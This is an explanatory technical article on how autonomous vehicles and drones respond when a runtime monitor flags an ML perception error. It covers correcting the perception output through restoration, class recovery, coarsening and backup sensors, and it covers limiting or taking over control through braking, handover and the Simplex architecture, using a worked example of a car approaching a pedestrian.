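# Responding to a flagged machine-learning perception component: correcting its output or intervening in control

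## What is a flag, and where in the system can a reaction act?

Autonomous vehicles, drones and mobile robots use machine learning (ML) to turn camera images, radar echoes and lidar scans (distance measurements from laser pulses) into a description of their surroundings. The trained model that produces this description is the ML perception component. In a road vehicle it is often an object detector, which takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. These models make errors, and testing before release does not find them all, because nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like and no test set covers every street. Engineers therefore add a monitor, which checks the ML perception component or the vehicle at run time. The monitor raises a flag when it finds an ML input or output that looks untrustworthy.

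A reaction is whatever the system does after the flag; some papers call it a recovery mechanism or an intervention. A perception-level reaction changes, replaces or discards the perception output before the planning software uses it. A control-level reaction limits, overrides or replaces the driving commands, for example by decelerating. Which one makes sense depends on how much can be learned about the error from the flag, how much time remains, and what the vehicle can still do without the flagged component.

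### From the sensor to the brakes

Most automated vehicles process information in a chain. Sensors deliver raw data, and the ML perception component turns the data into a list of objects with positions. The planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed. The controller converts the plan into driving commands, such as a steering angle or a braking force, for the actuators (the motors and valves that move the steering and the brakes). Real vehicles also merge data from several sensors and track objects from one image to the next, but the order of the steps is the same. If the perception component leaves a pedestrian off the list, the planner does not account for that pedestrian and the vehicle does not brake.

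A reaction can act at five places in this chain. The first is the input, where the system can drop a bad image before the detector processes it, clean the image up, or switch to another camera. The second is the perception output, where the system can delete a doubtful box, move it, or add an object that a different sensor has measured. Reactions at either place are perception-level reactions because they change the description of the scene that the planner receives.

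Further along, the system can act on the plan by choosing a lower speed or a wider gap, without changing the list of objects. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl on safety arguments, describe a vehicle whose sensors cannot determine whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian. The vehicle keeps both possibilities open until a new observation decides between them, or until it has to take an action that is safe in either case, such as braking. The fourth place is the driving command, where a separate safety component applies the brakes regardless of the plan. The fifth is the handover to a person, such as a driver in the car or a remote operator.

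Reactions late in the chain usually need a fallback, which is a simpler or separate component or manoeuvre that takes over when the main one can no longer be relied on. For a road vehicle, the last resort is often a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which automatically brings the car to a stable stop when it cannot continue its trip.

A monitor can trigger a reaction elsewhere in the system. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for both monitors on a single sensor and monitors on the whole vehicle, and they grade possible reactions by how severe the problem is and how quickly the vehicle must respond. The reactions range from a brief course correction, to driving on at reduced speed and capability, to a temporary halt, to abandoning the trip. A monitor that uses only camera images could trigger any of these.

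### A car 40 metres from a pedestrian

The running example is a car driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) toward a pedestrian who is standing in its lane 40 m ahead. A monitor has just flagged the car's pedestrian detector.

At constant speed the car reaches the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², stops it in about 12 m, so the car could wait 2 seconds and still stop in time. Comfortable braking at 3 m/s² takes about 32 m, which leaves less than 0.6 seconds for the decision. (Both figures ignore the short delay before the brakes reach full force.)

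The car has only the detector's list and the flag. The list may be correct, or the detector may have missed the pedestrian, placed the box on the pavement, labelled the person as a post, or added a second pedestrian who does not exist. The flag can look the same in all of these cases.

### What a flag contains

What a flag means depends on what the monitor observes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three groups on this basis. The first group checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for, such as clear daylight or a range of positions. These monitors mostly apply fixed rules, often to data from extra sensors. The second group looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model learned from. In the paper's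 test case, an aircraft locates the runway with a camera, and the out-of-distribution monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, the disorder of the pixel values) and amount of edges in each image. It raises a flag if any of these four numbers is extreme compared with the training images. The third group checks the model's internal activations or its output for signs of an actual error.

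Monitors can also use a sensor that the model does not. In their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) describe one monitor that compares the shapes in a model's labelled image with lidar points, and another that uses a second camera to find objects the detector has missed.

A flag from a design-domain check means that conditions are outside the design domain, and an out-of-distribution flag means that the image is unusual. In either case, the detector's list of pedestrians may still be correct. A flag based on the model's activations is closer to a report of an error, but Dario and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether strange data or a misreading by the model caused the anomaly. Conditions that are familiar from training may also be outside the design domain. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212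 training images of landings against the positions and angles that their design domain allows, and only about 64% were inside it.

None of these flags comes with the correct answer, and a monitor that reliably had it could replace the detector. Many flags do not even identify the kind of error. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), however, built a monitor specifically for missed people in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises a flag when the two diverge. Each training image had a single label, unsafe if the detector missed anyone and safe if it found everyone. The flag therefore means that at least one person is probably missing from the detector's list, but it does not indicate who, where or how many. In the running example, it could refer to the pedestrian 40 m ahead or to somebody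 on the far pavement. Zimmermann and colleagues mention locating the failure as a possible extension and leave the reaction to downstream controllers, which might start a minimal-risk manoeuvre or query a human operator.

Some monitors provide more information. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents one that tracks objects over time, and reports a case in which glare made the detector miss a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised a flag because a person it had been tracking at close range had disappeared from the output without leaving the monitored area. Such a flag implies a last known position, which a perception-level reaction could use. At an assumed ten frames a second, the 12 frames would last 1.2 seconds, during which the car in the running example would travel 17 m. Tracking does not help, however, if the detector never found the pedestrian. Confidence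 scores do not solve this either. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for lidar-based detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, and therefore no low score to notice.

Monitors can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a flag on an output that was correct or harmless, and a missed error is a dangerous ML error that raised no flag. Zimmermann and colleagues measured both on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Their detector found 64.3% of the people in the test images. With the monitor set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector had found 84.5% of the people in the unflagged images and missed the other 15.5%. On images with rain, snow or fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. These figures don't measure danger on the road, because everyday photographs include small and half-hidden people who would be irrelevant to a driver,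 but they do show that the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the output is correct.

The results in *Taming Silent Failures* look far better, with 29 of 31 silent failures caught and no false alarms in normal operation. But with only 31 events, a standard 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from just under 80% to 99%.

### What sets off a flag

Ferreira and colleagues group the inputs that can cause a perception model to make errors, which they call threats. The simplest kind is ordinary data that the model gets wrong. A detector trained on thousands of pedestrians beside parked cars can still miss another one, even in good light and with a clean lens. No current model is flawless, even on test data drawn from the same source as its training data.

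Another threat is an object from a class the model does not have. The survey's example is a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose model was trained on Cityscapes, a set of labelled street scenes with no class for dogs. Any label the model gives the dog will be wrong, so the survey advises against reactions that depend on getting a better prediction from the model.

Sensor faults and bad weather change how the scene looks while its content stays the same. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the example of fog causing a wrong lane detection, which makes the car drift into the neighbouring lane. For this kind of threat, the system can sometimes address the cause by filtering the image or switching to a backup sensor.

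Familiar objects can also appear in unusual forms. A model trained only on upright trucks and pedestrians in summer clothes may not recognise an overturned truck or a pedestrian in heavy winter clothing. Ferreira and colleagues write that noise removal and backup sensors cannot handle this threat. That seems right for a second camera feeding a similar model, but it is too strong for lidar, which would still receive echoes from the truck even if the classifier failed to recognise it.

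The remaining threat is deliberate attack, such as painting black lines on the road that the model mistakes for lane markings. These inputs tend to fool general-purpose monitors as well as the model, so the survey recommends dedicated monitors.

A threat is only a potential cause of error. The detector in the running example may still find the pedestrian through light fog, in which case a monitor that flags all fog would raise a false alarm. Ferreira and colleagues cite their earlier benchmark, in which most monitors based on out-of-distribution detection raised many false alarms and missed many errors when tested against actual model failures. An error is also not always a hazard. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp does not affect the drive, and work cited in the survey found that an obstacle detector's errors endanger a car only at certain speeds and distances. A flag that matters at 50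 km/h and a distance of 40 m could be unimportant at walking pace in an empty car park.

### Safety against availability

According to Ferreira and colleagues, a good monitor must deliver both safety and availability within the limits of the vehicle's computing hardware. Safety means the vehicle avoids states that lead to harm. Availability is how far the system can still carry out its task, which for a car is getting its passengers to their destination at a reasonable speed.

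*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* explicitly excludes the trivial solution of a car that never moves. The corrected system must be safe and should also interfere as little as possible with normal driving. The second requirement is soft because interference is hard to measure. The survey gives a more realistic example of the problem. A laser scanner can measure the distance to any obstacle, but it cannot tell a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly is enough. A safety system that relied on the laser alone would have to stop for every obstacle.

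False alarms make this conflict worse because the monitor checks so many images. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every two seconds on average, though the alarms would come in bursts because consecutive images resemble each other. A car that braked at every flag could hardly drive. The designer can make the system wait for several flags in a row, but waiting half a second brings the car in the running example 7 m closer to the pedestrian and uses up nearly all the time that comfortable braking allows.

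A reaction can also trade safety for availability. If the system responds to the flag by filling in the pedestrian's probable position and driving on, availability stays high, but the pedestrian's safety depends on a guess. A poor reaction can reduce both safety and availability, as when a false alarm stops the car abruptly in front of a close follower. Bloomfield and colleagues list monitors that flag too much, as well as those that flag too little, among the possible sources of unsafe behaviour. They add that an attacker could exploit the reaction by crafting inputs that trip the monitor and force the vehicle into degraded operation. This attack can work even if the detector makes no errors.

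### Why the reaction has had less attention

Ferreira and colleagues organized their survey around the questions a safety engineer would ask about a monitor: which threats it addresses, how to derive its requirements from safety objectives, how it detects a failure, what the system then does, and how to evaluate the result. Earlier surveys sorted the existing papers, and since most papers deal with detecting unsafe predictions, the surveys did too. Ferreira and colleagues found comparatively little on what the system does after detecting a failure. They write that in most studies of ML monitoring the alert is "a basic flag", and that researchers do not usually investigate more complex actions.

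This judgement comes from reading the literature, not from a count. Newer work partly supports it. *TRIM* treats the binary alert as the decision a monitor has to make, and Dario and colleagues score their runway monitors on which images the monitors accept or reject, not on what the aircraft does after a rejection. An earlier paper by Ferreira, *Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems*, named both detection and reaction as difficulties in applying safety monitors to ML.

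Part of the explanation is probably practical. Researchers can test a detection method on stored images, but they need a simulator or a road to test a reaction, because its outcome depends on the vehicle's speed and surroundings. Ferreira and colleagues list matching detection and reaction mechanisms to particular tasks among the field's open challenges, and they single out control procedures that bring a complex vehicle back to safety as deserving more attention.

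## How can the perception output be corrected?

A perception-level reaction repairs the description of the scene so that the planner can continue. Ferreira and colleagues restrict most of these repairs to specific threats, because each method deals with one kind of damage. Speed also matters, because the car in the running example has about 2 seconds before even hard braking would be too late.

### Cleaning the image and running the detector again

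When fog, rain or a dirty lens has degraded an image, the system can try to remove the degradation and run the same detector on the result. The restoring model is often an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it to produce a clean image from a damaged one. Ferreira and colleagues list variants for haze, bad exposure, water drops and random noise, as well as inpainting, which fills a block of dead pixels with content that fits the surroundings. All of these methods require knowing what kind of damage is present, and a flag alone rarely contains that information.

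Fog is the best-documented case. The standard model of a foggy image is I = J·t + A·(1 − t). For each pixel, I is the recorded brightness, J is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. That share falls with distance d as t = e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog. To dehaze the image, a program can estimate A and t and then calculate J = (I − A·(1 − t)) / t. Many learned methods produce the clear image directly, without the formula, but their input images have lost the same light.

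In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) used this model to add five densities of fog to clear photographs of small drones. They scaled distance to run from 0 to 1 and raised β from 0.4 to 3.6. The share of light from the farthest points that reaches the camera falls from 67% in the thinnest fog to less than 3% in the densest. Suppose a pedestrian at that distance wears a coat 40 steps darker than the road behind it, on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The thinnest fog reduces the difference to 27 steps, which a dehazer can stretch back. The densest fog reduces it to about one step, the smallest difference the image can store, and dividing by t enlarges the noise as much as the contrast between coat and road.

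Pouladi and colleagues chose the best of four dehazing methods, then tested detectors on clear, foggy and restored images. Some detectors had been trained only on clear images, and others on mixtures that included fog. Fog mainly caused missed detections. Restoration helped most when the detector had been trained without fog, but including fog in the training data improved detection more consistently. Pouladi and colleagues cite similar findings from road driving, including Gupta and colleagues' comparison, in which training on bad-weather data generally worked better than restoring images before detection.

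The restoration model in the drone test learned from pairs of foggy and clear images. Anyone who has such pairs can train the detector on fog directly, which weakens the case for restoring images after a flag. Restoration therefore makes most sense where retraining the detector is impractical, for example because a supplier delivers it as a finished product.

*ADAM-Dehaze* (AlHindaassi, Alam and Karray, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its system classifies the fog as light, medium or heavy, then sends the image through a branch built for that density. The paper reports gains of up to 13 points in mean average precision (mAP), a score that rises when a detector finds more of the objects present and falls when it reports objects that are not there. The system optimises restoration and detection together, so the figure does not transfer to a dehazer added to an existing detector.

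An image can also look clean and still cause the model to make errors. *FogDrive* (2026) ranked three dehazers on synthetic driving scenes, first by how closely their output matched the clear original and then by how well a detector performed on it, and the two rankings differed. The dark channel prior, an older method, produces images that differ greatly from the original but have the strong contrast a detector relies on. Most of the loss in detection performance remained even after a nearly faithful reconstruction, because the fog had erased distant vehicles from the image.

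Many papers on restoration report detection scores only to show that a new method beats its rivals. These comparisons do not establish how much any method improves detection over the unrestored image, which a designer needs to know. *CFANet* (2026) reaches an mAP of 53.5% on real hazy photographs, ahead of the other restoration methods in its comparison. *Global Modeling Matters* (2025) tests rain removal on 2,496 real rainy driving scenes and beats one competitor by 0.01 in mAP, with a model about a thirtieth the size. In images processed by two other rain-removal methods, the detector missed some objects and reported others that did not exist.

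How much the choice of restorer matters also depends on the detector. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of methods for aerial images, found that the performance of a detector trained on clear images varied noticeably with the dehazer. The choice of dehazer mattered much less once the detector had adapted to dehazed images. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) notes that newer designs therefore tune the preprocessing and the detector together.

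These tests all concern weather, but the limit of restoration is easier to see with dead pixels. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 40 m away is about 40 pixels high. If a block of dead pixels covers the whole pedestrian, an inpainting model can use only the surrounding road and will most likely fill the block with more road.

If the camera takes ten images a second, restoration and the second detector run must together take no more than 100 milliseconds, or the system falls behind. Small networks may be fast enough. Meeting this limit is harder with diffusion models, which build up an image over many steps, and Pouladi and colleagues call the amount of computation these models require a major practical obstacle.

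### Replacing the predicted class

An adversarial attack slightly changes an image's pixels so that the model misclassifies it. A monitor that detects the attack reveals that the label is wrong, but not which label is right. In *Class Retrieval of Adversarial Attacks*, Al-Afandi and Horváth try to recover the correct label by attacking the image again.

The method assumes that the attack has pushed the image just over the boundary of its original class, so pushing it back should be easier than pushing it into any other class. The algorithm first rules out the class the model predicted. For each remaining class, it uses the attacker's technique to alter the image toward that class for a few steps, then measures how far the model's output still is from the target. It chooses the class with the smallest remaining distance.

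The abstract gives recovery rates of 88% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 53% on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 62% on ImageNet (larger photographs), although the body of the paper gives 94% for MNIST. These rates are all well above the 11% expected from random guessing among the nine remaining classes. The ImageNet model distinguishes a thousand classes, but the experiment confined both the attacks and the recovery to ten of them at a time.

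The method's computing time grows with the number of classes. Ten classes require nine counter-attacks, and at the three steps each that Al-Afandi and Horváth used on MNIST, this takes 27 forward and backward passes through the network. A thousand classes would require 999 counter-attacks. Al-Afandi and Horváth also assumed a perfect attack detector. If the detector raises a false alarm, the algorithm excludes the predicted class, which is correct, so the replacement is certain to be wrong.

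*On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs much less computation. They run a known attack on a set of images in advance and record which original classes each wrong class tends to come from. At run time, the system looks up the wrong class and returns the most probable original class. The lookup takes almost no time, but the method needs examples of the same attack on the same classifier.

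On handwritten digits, the table recovered the original class in 40% of cases. On photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it recovered the original class in 15% to 19% of cases after attacks meant only to cause some error. When the attacker chose at random which wrong class to produce, recovery fell to about 0.3%, no better than chance. An attacker who knows about the table can therefore defeat it without extra effort by choosing the wrong class this way.

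Replacing the classifier's label with the table's first choice can also make the output worse, as the scene results show. After an untargeted attack called DeepFool, the strongest classifier's label still matched the true scene in 42.5% of the test images, while the table's first choice matched it in 13.2%. Replacement would have reduced accuracy by a smaller margin after the other untargeted attack that Li and colleagues tested. Replacement helped against an attack that steers the model to the least likely class, where the classifier was almost never right and the table was right about 5% of the time.

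Both papers study the classification of whole images, and neither involves a vehicle. Ferreira and colleagues call it an open question whether such methods work against threats other than deliberate attack.

### Falling back to a coarser class

When a label is too specific for the evidence, the system can report a more general one. Ferreira and colleagues, extending earlier work by Salay and colleagues, suggest that a system unsure whether an object is a car or a truck could report "vehicle". The system takes every class whose probability exceeds a threshold and reports their closest common ancestor in a tree of classes drawn up in advance.

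Suppose the tree groups cars and trucks under "vehicle", and vehicles and pedestrians under "road user", with a threshold of 0.25. Since an object cannot be both a car and a truck, the probability of the merged class is the sum of the probabilities of the classes it combines.

| Car | Truck | Pedestrian | Reported class | What the planner can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | car (0.80) | everything it normally would |
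| 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 | vehicle (0.92) | following distance and right of way, but not the object's length |
| 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.48 | road user (1.00) | that it must not hit the object, and little about where the object will go |

Coarsening works best in the second row. A planner that ignores labels scored below 0.5 would have dropped the object, but after coarsening it receives the label "vehicle" with a score of 0.92. It can follow at a safe distance by assuming the worst case, that the object is as long as a truck and as agile as a car. Deciding whether to overtake is harder. If a truck is 12 m longer than a car and the speed difference is 5 m/s, passing the truck takes 2.4 seconds longer, so a cautious planner stays behind.

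In the third row, the merged class is certain but carries almost no information. The planner has to leave room both for a pedestrian stepping sideways and for a truck pulling away at speed. How much this matters depends on where the object is. If it is in the car's own lane 40 m ahead, braking is right in either case. If it is at the kerb, the car could pass a parked truck at normal speed, but a pedestrian might step out.

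Coarsening takes only a few additions, so it adds almost no delay, but it relies on the model's probabilities. In the second row, the object still has a 0.08 probability of being a pedestrian, which the label "vehicle" leaves out. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would include the pedestrian but change the answer to "road user", with the loss of information just described. Neural networks also tend to be overconfident, and if a model gives a pedestrian a 0.97 probability of being a post, no merging occurs. Coarsening also cannot correct a missed object or a misplaced box.

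### Recomputing with another component

The system can correct a flagged output by replacing part of the perception pipeline and computing the output again. Ferreira and colleagues name three substitutes: a backup sensor, a higher resolution in part of the image, and another model from an ensemble (a group of models that perform the same task).

A backup sensor is useful when a camera fails, provided that the monitor can distinguish a camera failure from a model failure. If the backup is already running, switching to it takes about one image interval. Fog will affect a second camera of the same type too, so a sensor that works on a different physical principle is more useful. Pouladi and colleagues cite work by Bijelic and colleagues in which combining several types of sensor improved detection in weather absent from the training data. In some designs, the backup is an entire perception path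 without ML.

Ensembles work when their members make different mistakes. If three detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, all three miss the same person only once in a thousand cases. If they learned from the same images and fail on the same people, the figure stays near 10%. The system also needs a rule for disagreements. Accepting a detection from any member gives the fewest missed pedestrians and the most false detections, while requiring all members to agree does the reverse. A majority vote falls in between. With three independent detectors that each miss 10% of pedestrians, it would miss about 3%. Running several models on every image takes computing time that many vehicles lack, and loading a spare model only after a flag uses up part of the 2 seconds.

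### Emergency landing of a drone

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) reports the fullest test of a local increase in resolution. It considers a 7 kg drone that flies about 120 m above a city to deliver medical equipment. If the drone loses navigation but can still steer, it has to find a place to land. A parachute protects people on the ground from a direct hit, but not drivers on a busy road, where even a slow landing could cause a fatal accident. The drone therefore has to recognise roads from the air, which requires ML.

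Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) built and evaluated a complete version in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*. The system shrinks the camera image to about a fourteenth of its pixels, because segmenting it at full resolution takes about a minute. A segmentation model then assigns a class such as road, building or tree to every pixel. The system discards every spot with a road, car or building inside a safety radius, groups the remaining spots into a few candidate landing zones, and ranks the zones by hazard.

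The system then crops the area around the best candidate from the original image and runs the same model on it at full resolution. If the model finds a road, a car or a building in the sharper image, the system rejects the candidate and checks the next one. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens the parachute where it is. The system examines these areas because the drone might land there, whether or not the model was uncertain about them.

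Guerin and colleagues tested the system on 70 aerial images, first unaltered and then with five kinds of artificial damage. They used the correct labels to give each landing zone a true hazard score, which was 1 if the zone contained anything unsafe and at most 0.5 otherwise. The safety gain is the average reduction in this score. The table's first column gives the gain from choosing a zone with the small image instead of opening the parachute on the spot. The second gives what the full-resolution check adds, and the last gives the added gain when the check also uses coarser classes.

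| Image | Gain from choosing a zone | Added by full-resolution check | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Added with coarser classes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.502 | 0.144 | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.122 |
| Brightness | 0.396 | 0.144 | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.164 |
| Fog | 0.327 | 0.099 | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.091 |
| Motion blur | 0.321 | 0.026 | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.016 |
| Shifted pixels | 0.500 | 0.134 | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.053 |
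| Pixel trap (sensor defect) | 0.519 | 0.087 | 85.8% | 17.0% | 0.055 |

The check improved the choice of zone under every condition and took an average of 0.5 to 2.6 seconds per image. However, in fog it accepted about a third of the unsafe zones it examined. Under motion blur it rejected nearly all the unsafe zones, but it also rejected half of the safe ones, and the drone's choice of zone barely improved.

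The coarser classes came from a hierarchy based on the risk of landing. When the component could not tell a tree from a person, the output became "safe", because the parachute limits the harm to people. When it could not tell a tree from a road, the output was rejected. The hierarchy has to suit the task, since a car that merged trees and people in this way would be lethal. Coarsening caught more unsafe zones under all six conditions, but it lowered the safety gain in all but the brightness test because it also rejected more of the good zones.

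A third technique, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. It changed the results very little and took about 30 seconds or more under most conditions. Guerin and colleagues conclude that richer information about the scene helped more than better estimates of the model's uncertainty. They suspect dropout had little effect because their network has only two layers that support it.

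These results come from still images, not flights, and the researchers chose the weights in the hazard score. In a car, a 2-second check would use up all the time available in the running example. The check would also need a location to examine, and many flags do not give one.

### Discarding the output or holding the last one

The system can also discard the flagged output. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor for objects that move in a regular rhythm, such as parts on a production line. It learns where an object should be at a given moment and discards detections that do not fit. This is fast and does not require knowing the cause of the error, but it depends on motion far more predictable than street traffic. On the road, discarding a detection can also keep the car from braking.

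Discarding a whole list of objects, rather than one box, requires a planner that can distinguish "no information" from "no objects". Otherwise, it will receive an empty list and plan for an empty road.

Holding the last trusted list avoids this problem for a short time. The system keeps the earlier positions, subtracts the car's own movement, and may extend each object's path at its last known speed. In the glare incident from *Taming Silent Failures*, in which a detector lost a visible pedestrian for 12 images, holding would have kept the pedestrian on the list. But the estimate soon becomes outdated. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 m, half the width of a typical lane, during the 1.2-second gap.

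A held list also contains only what the detector had already found. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van during the gap, the old list does not include them. A hold therefore needs a time limit and a fallback for when it expires.

### Matching the correction to the threat

Restoration, backup sensors and short holds suit damage to the signal, when the scene is ordinary but the image is bad. Class replacement applies to deliberate attacks of a kind the designers prepared for. Coarsening suits an object of a known class that the model cannot reliably distinguish from a similar one. An ensemble can help with ordinary mistakes if its members differ enough.

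Several of these methods fail on an unknown object because the model has no correct label for it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car built for Europe that meets a Chinese traffic sign. Sharpening the image would not supply the missing label. Class replacement would return another European sign, and a second model trained on European signs would have the same gap. Reporting "traffic sign" would be correct if the designers included that class in the tree and the probabilities fell on signs, but that label would not specify what the sign requires. Hodge and colleagues contrast this with a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images. Another model with better training data might label that sign correctly.

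When an unknown object is in the lane, measuring its position is more useful than improving its label. Lidar can show that something a metre high is 40 m ahead, and the car can avoid it without knowing that it is a dog.

### Driving on with an output that may be wrong

The best argument for correcting perception is that the planner still has a full list of objects, so the vehicle can steer, change lanes or yield and need not stop. Correction can also make false alarms less harmful. If a monitor wrongly flags a good image, a well-behaved restorer should change it little, a merged class is still correct, and a backup sensor detects the same pedestrian. But replacing one class with another turns a false alarm into an error.

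However, a corrected output may still be wrong and no longer carry a flag. Suppose a system detects 100 attacks and corrects the labels at the 62% recovery rate that Al-Afandi and Horváth report for ImageNet. It then has 62 correct labels and 38 wrong ones, instead of 100 wrong labels that were all flagged as untrustworthy. If it clears the flags, the planner treats all 100 labels alike. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the vehicle would have done without the correction and on what the 38 errors lead to.

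The monitor can be run again on the corrected output, but this check can fail for the same reason as the correction. A monitor that measures brightness, contrast and edges will tend to accept a dehazed image, because dehazing restores those properties even when it cannot recover a pedestrian hidden by the fog. Restoration, class replacement and coarsening all rework data that the system already had, so the check is more informative when it uses information that the correction did not, such as lidar points or the full-resolution patch in the drone system.

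The system can also leave the flag in place after the correction, to warn the planner that the list has been repaired. The planner can then reduce speed or leave wider gaps. This gives up some of the availability that correction was meant to preserve, and it only works if the planner has rules for using a flagged list.

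## How can a safety system take over or limit control?

A safety system can intervene in control without identifying what went wrong in perception, but the vehicle then drives more slowly, stops, or needs help from a person.

### From limiting the car to stopping it

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists constraints, recovery and human takeover among the safety mechanisms for robots that use learned models. For a road vehicle, these range from small limits on the driving commands to ending the trip. The table orders them by how much each one limits the drive, so the minimal-risk manoeuvre comes last even though it may brake more softly than an emergency stop. The last column applies each one to the running example, a car at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 40 m ahead.

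| Reaction | Module that carries it out | Effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid acceleration | a filter between the controller and the actuators | the car still reaches the pedestrian in 2.9 s |
| Lower the speed limit or widen the following distance | the planner, working with stricter limits | once the car is down to 30 km/h, hard braking takes 4 m instead of 12 m |
| Decelerate gently (2 m/s²) | the planner or the controller | hard braking remains possible for 3.6 s instead of 2.0 s |
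| Switch to a simpler controller | a decision module in front of the actuators | depends on what the simpler controller does |
| Hand over to a person | the driver interface, then the driver or remote operator | at constant speed, each second of delay brings the car 14 m closer |
| Brake hard (8 m/s²) | a separate emergency-braking component | the car stops in 12 m |
| Perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre | a backup planner and controller | the car stops in its lane or at the roadside, and the trip ends |

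The mild reactions alone cannot resolve an emergency. A car that only slows at 2 m/s² still hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h. But slowing gently gives the monitor another 1.6 seconds to examine new images before the car has to brake hard. If the flag proves false after half a second, the car has slowed by less than 4 km/h.

The effect also depends on which module intervenes. A planner can reduce speed smoothly because it controls the whole path, but it relies on the flagged list. A filter after the planner works regardless of what the planner does, but it can only reduce a command, not choose another route.

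Handover requires a person who is ready to drive. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* (Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues) summarises manufacturers' annual reports on test vehicles. Test drivers initiated 89% of the changes from automated to manual driving, and the automated systems initiated the other 11%. Apple reported 5,982 such changes, against 170 for Waymo and nine for Cruise, so Apple's test programme strongly affects these shares. Unlike passengers, test drivers also watch the road throughout.

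For the most severe reactions, Forrai and colleagues propose a backup controller that can stop the car in its own lane, stop it in the emergency lane, or move it to the emergency lane and drive it slowly to the nearest garage.

### The Simplex architecture

According to Ferreira and colleagues, the most widely used reaction to a dangerous error is to switch to a simpler controller that does not use the faulty ML component. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues introduced for control systems in general. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which engineers may be unable to verify, normally drives. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify that it is safe. A decision module switches between them.

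In each decision period, which might last 0.1 seconds, the high-performance controller proposes a command, and the decision module calculates which states the vehicle could reach by the end of the period. If the simple controller could keep the vehicle safe starting from any of those states, the module sends the command to the actuators. Otherwise, it discards the command and puts the simple controller in charge. It has to switch one period early, while the simple controller can still recover.

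The states from which the simple controller can recover form the recoverable region, R. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define R as the largest set of states with two properties. It contains no unsafe state, such as a collision, and from any state in it, the simple controller's next command leads to another state in it. A vehicle that is in R when the simple controller takes over therefore stays in R and never reaches an unsafe state. The high-performance controller may remain in charge as long as

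Reach(s, a, Δ) ⊆ R.

Here s is the current state (including the vehicle's speed and its distance from obstacles), a is the proposed command, and Δ is the decision period. Reach(s, a, Δ) is the set of all states the vehicle could reach within that period. The symbol ⊆ means the whole set must lie inside R, so even one reachable state outside R causes a switch.

Phan and colleagues give three ways to check the condition. The one that needs the least computation shrinks R by the maximum distance the state can move in one period, and switches whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. This is cautious because it assumes the worst command at every step. If the vehicle's behaviour is fully predictable, the module can simulate the actual command for one period. Otherwise, it has to calculate the set of reachable states.

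A safety system needs to check whether the vehicle can stay safe, not only whether it is safe now. A car that is 5 m from a pedestrian and travelling at 50 km/h has not hit anyone, but it can no longer stop in time. Forrai and colleagues therefore distinguish states that satisfy a safety constraint now from states in which the backup controller would keep satisfying it. Their method tests a state by simulating the backup controller forward in time. The result depends on the backup controller, since one that can swerve may avoid a collision in states where one that only brakes would not.

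Suppose the simple controller in the running example brakes at 8 m/s², the decision period is 0.1 seconds, and the main controller can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s². In one period, the car could cover 1.4 m and reach 14.2 m/s, and would then need 12.6 m to stop. With a margin of 2 m, the condition holds as long as the pedestrian is more than 16 m away. If the car kept a constant speed, the main controller would keep control for another 1.7 seconds.

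Real vehicles need more room because they respond late. Forrai and colleagues measured a 0.3-second delay before their test vehicle began to respond to an acceleration command, after which the acceleration built up with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. If the brakes respond the same way, the car needs about 7 m more, and the module has to switch when the pedestrian is 23 m away.

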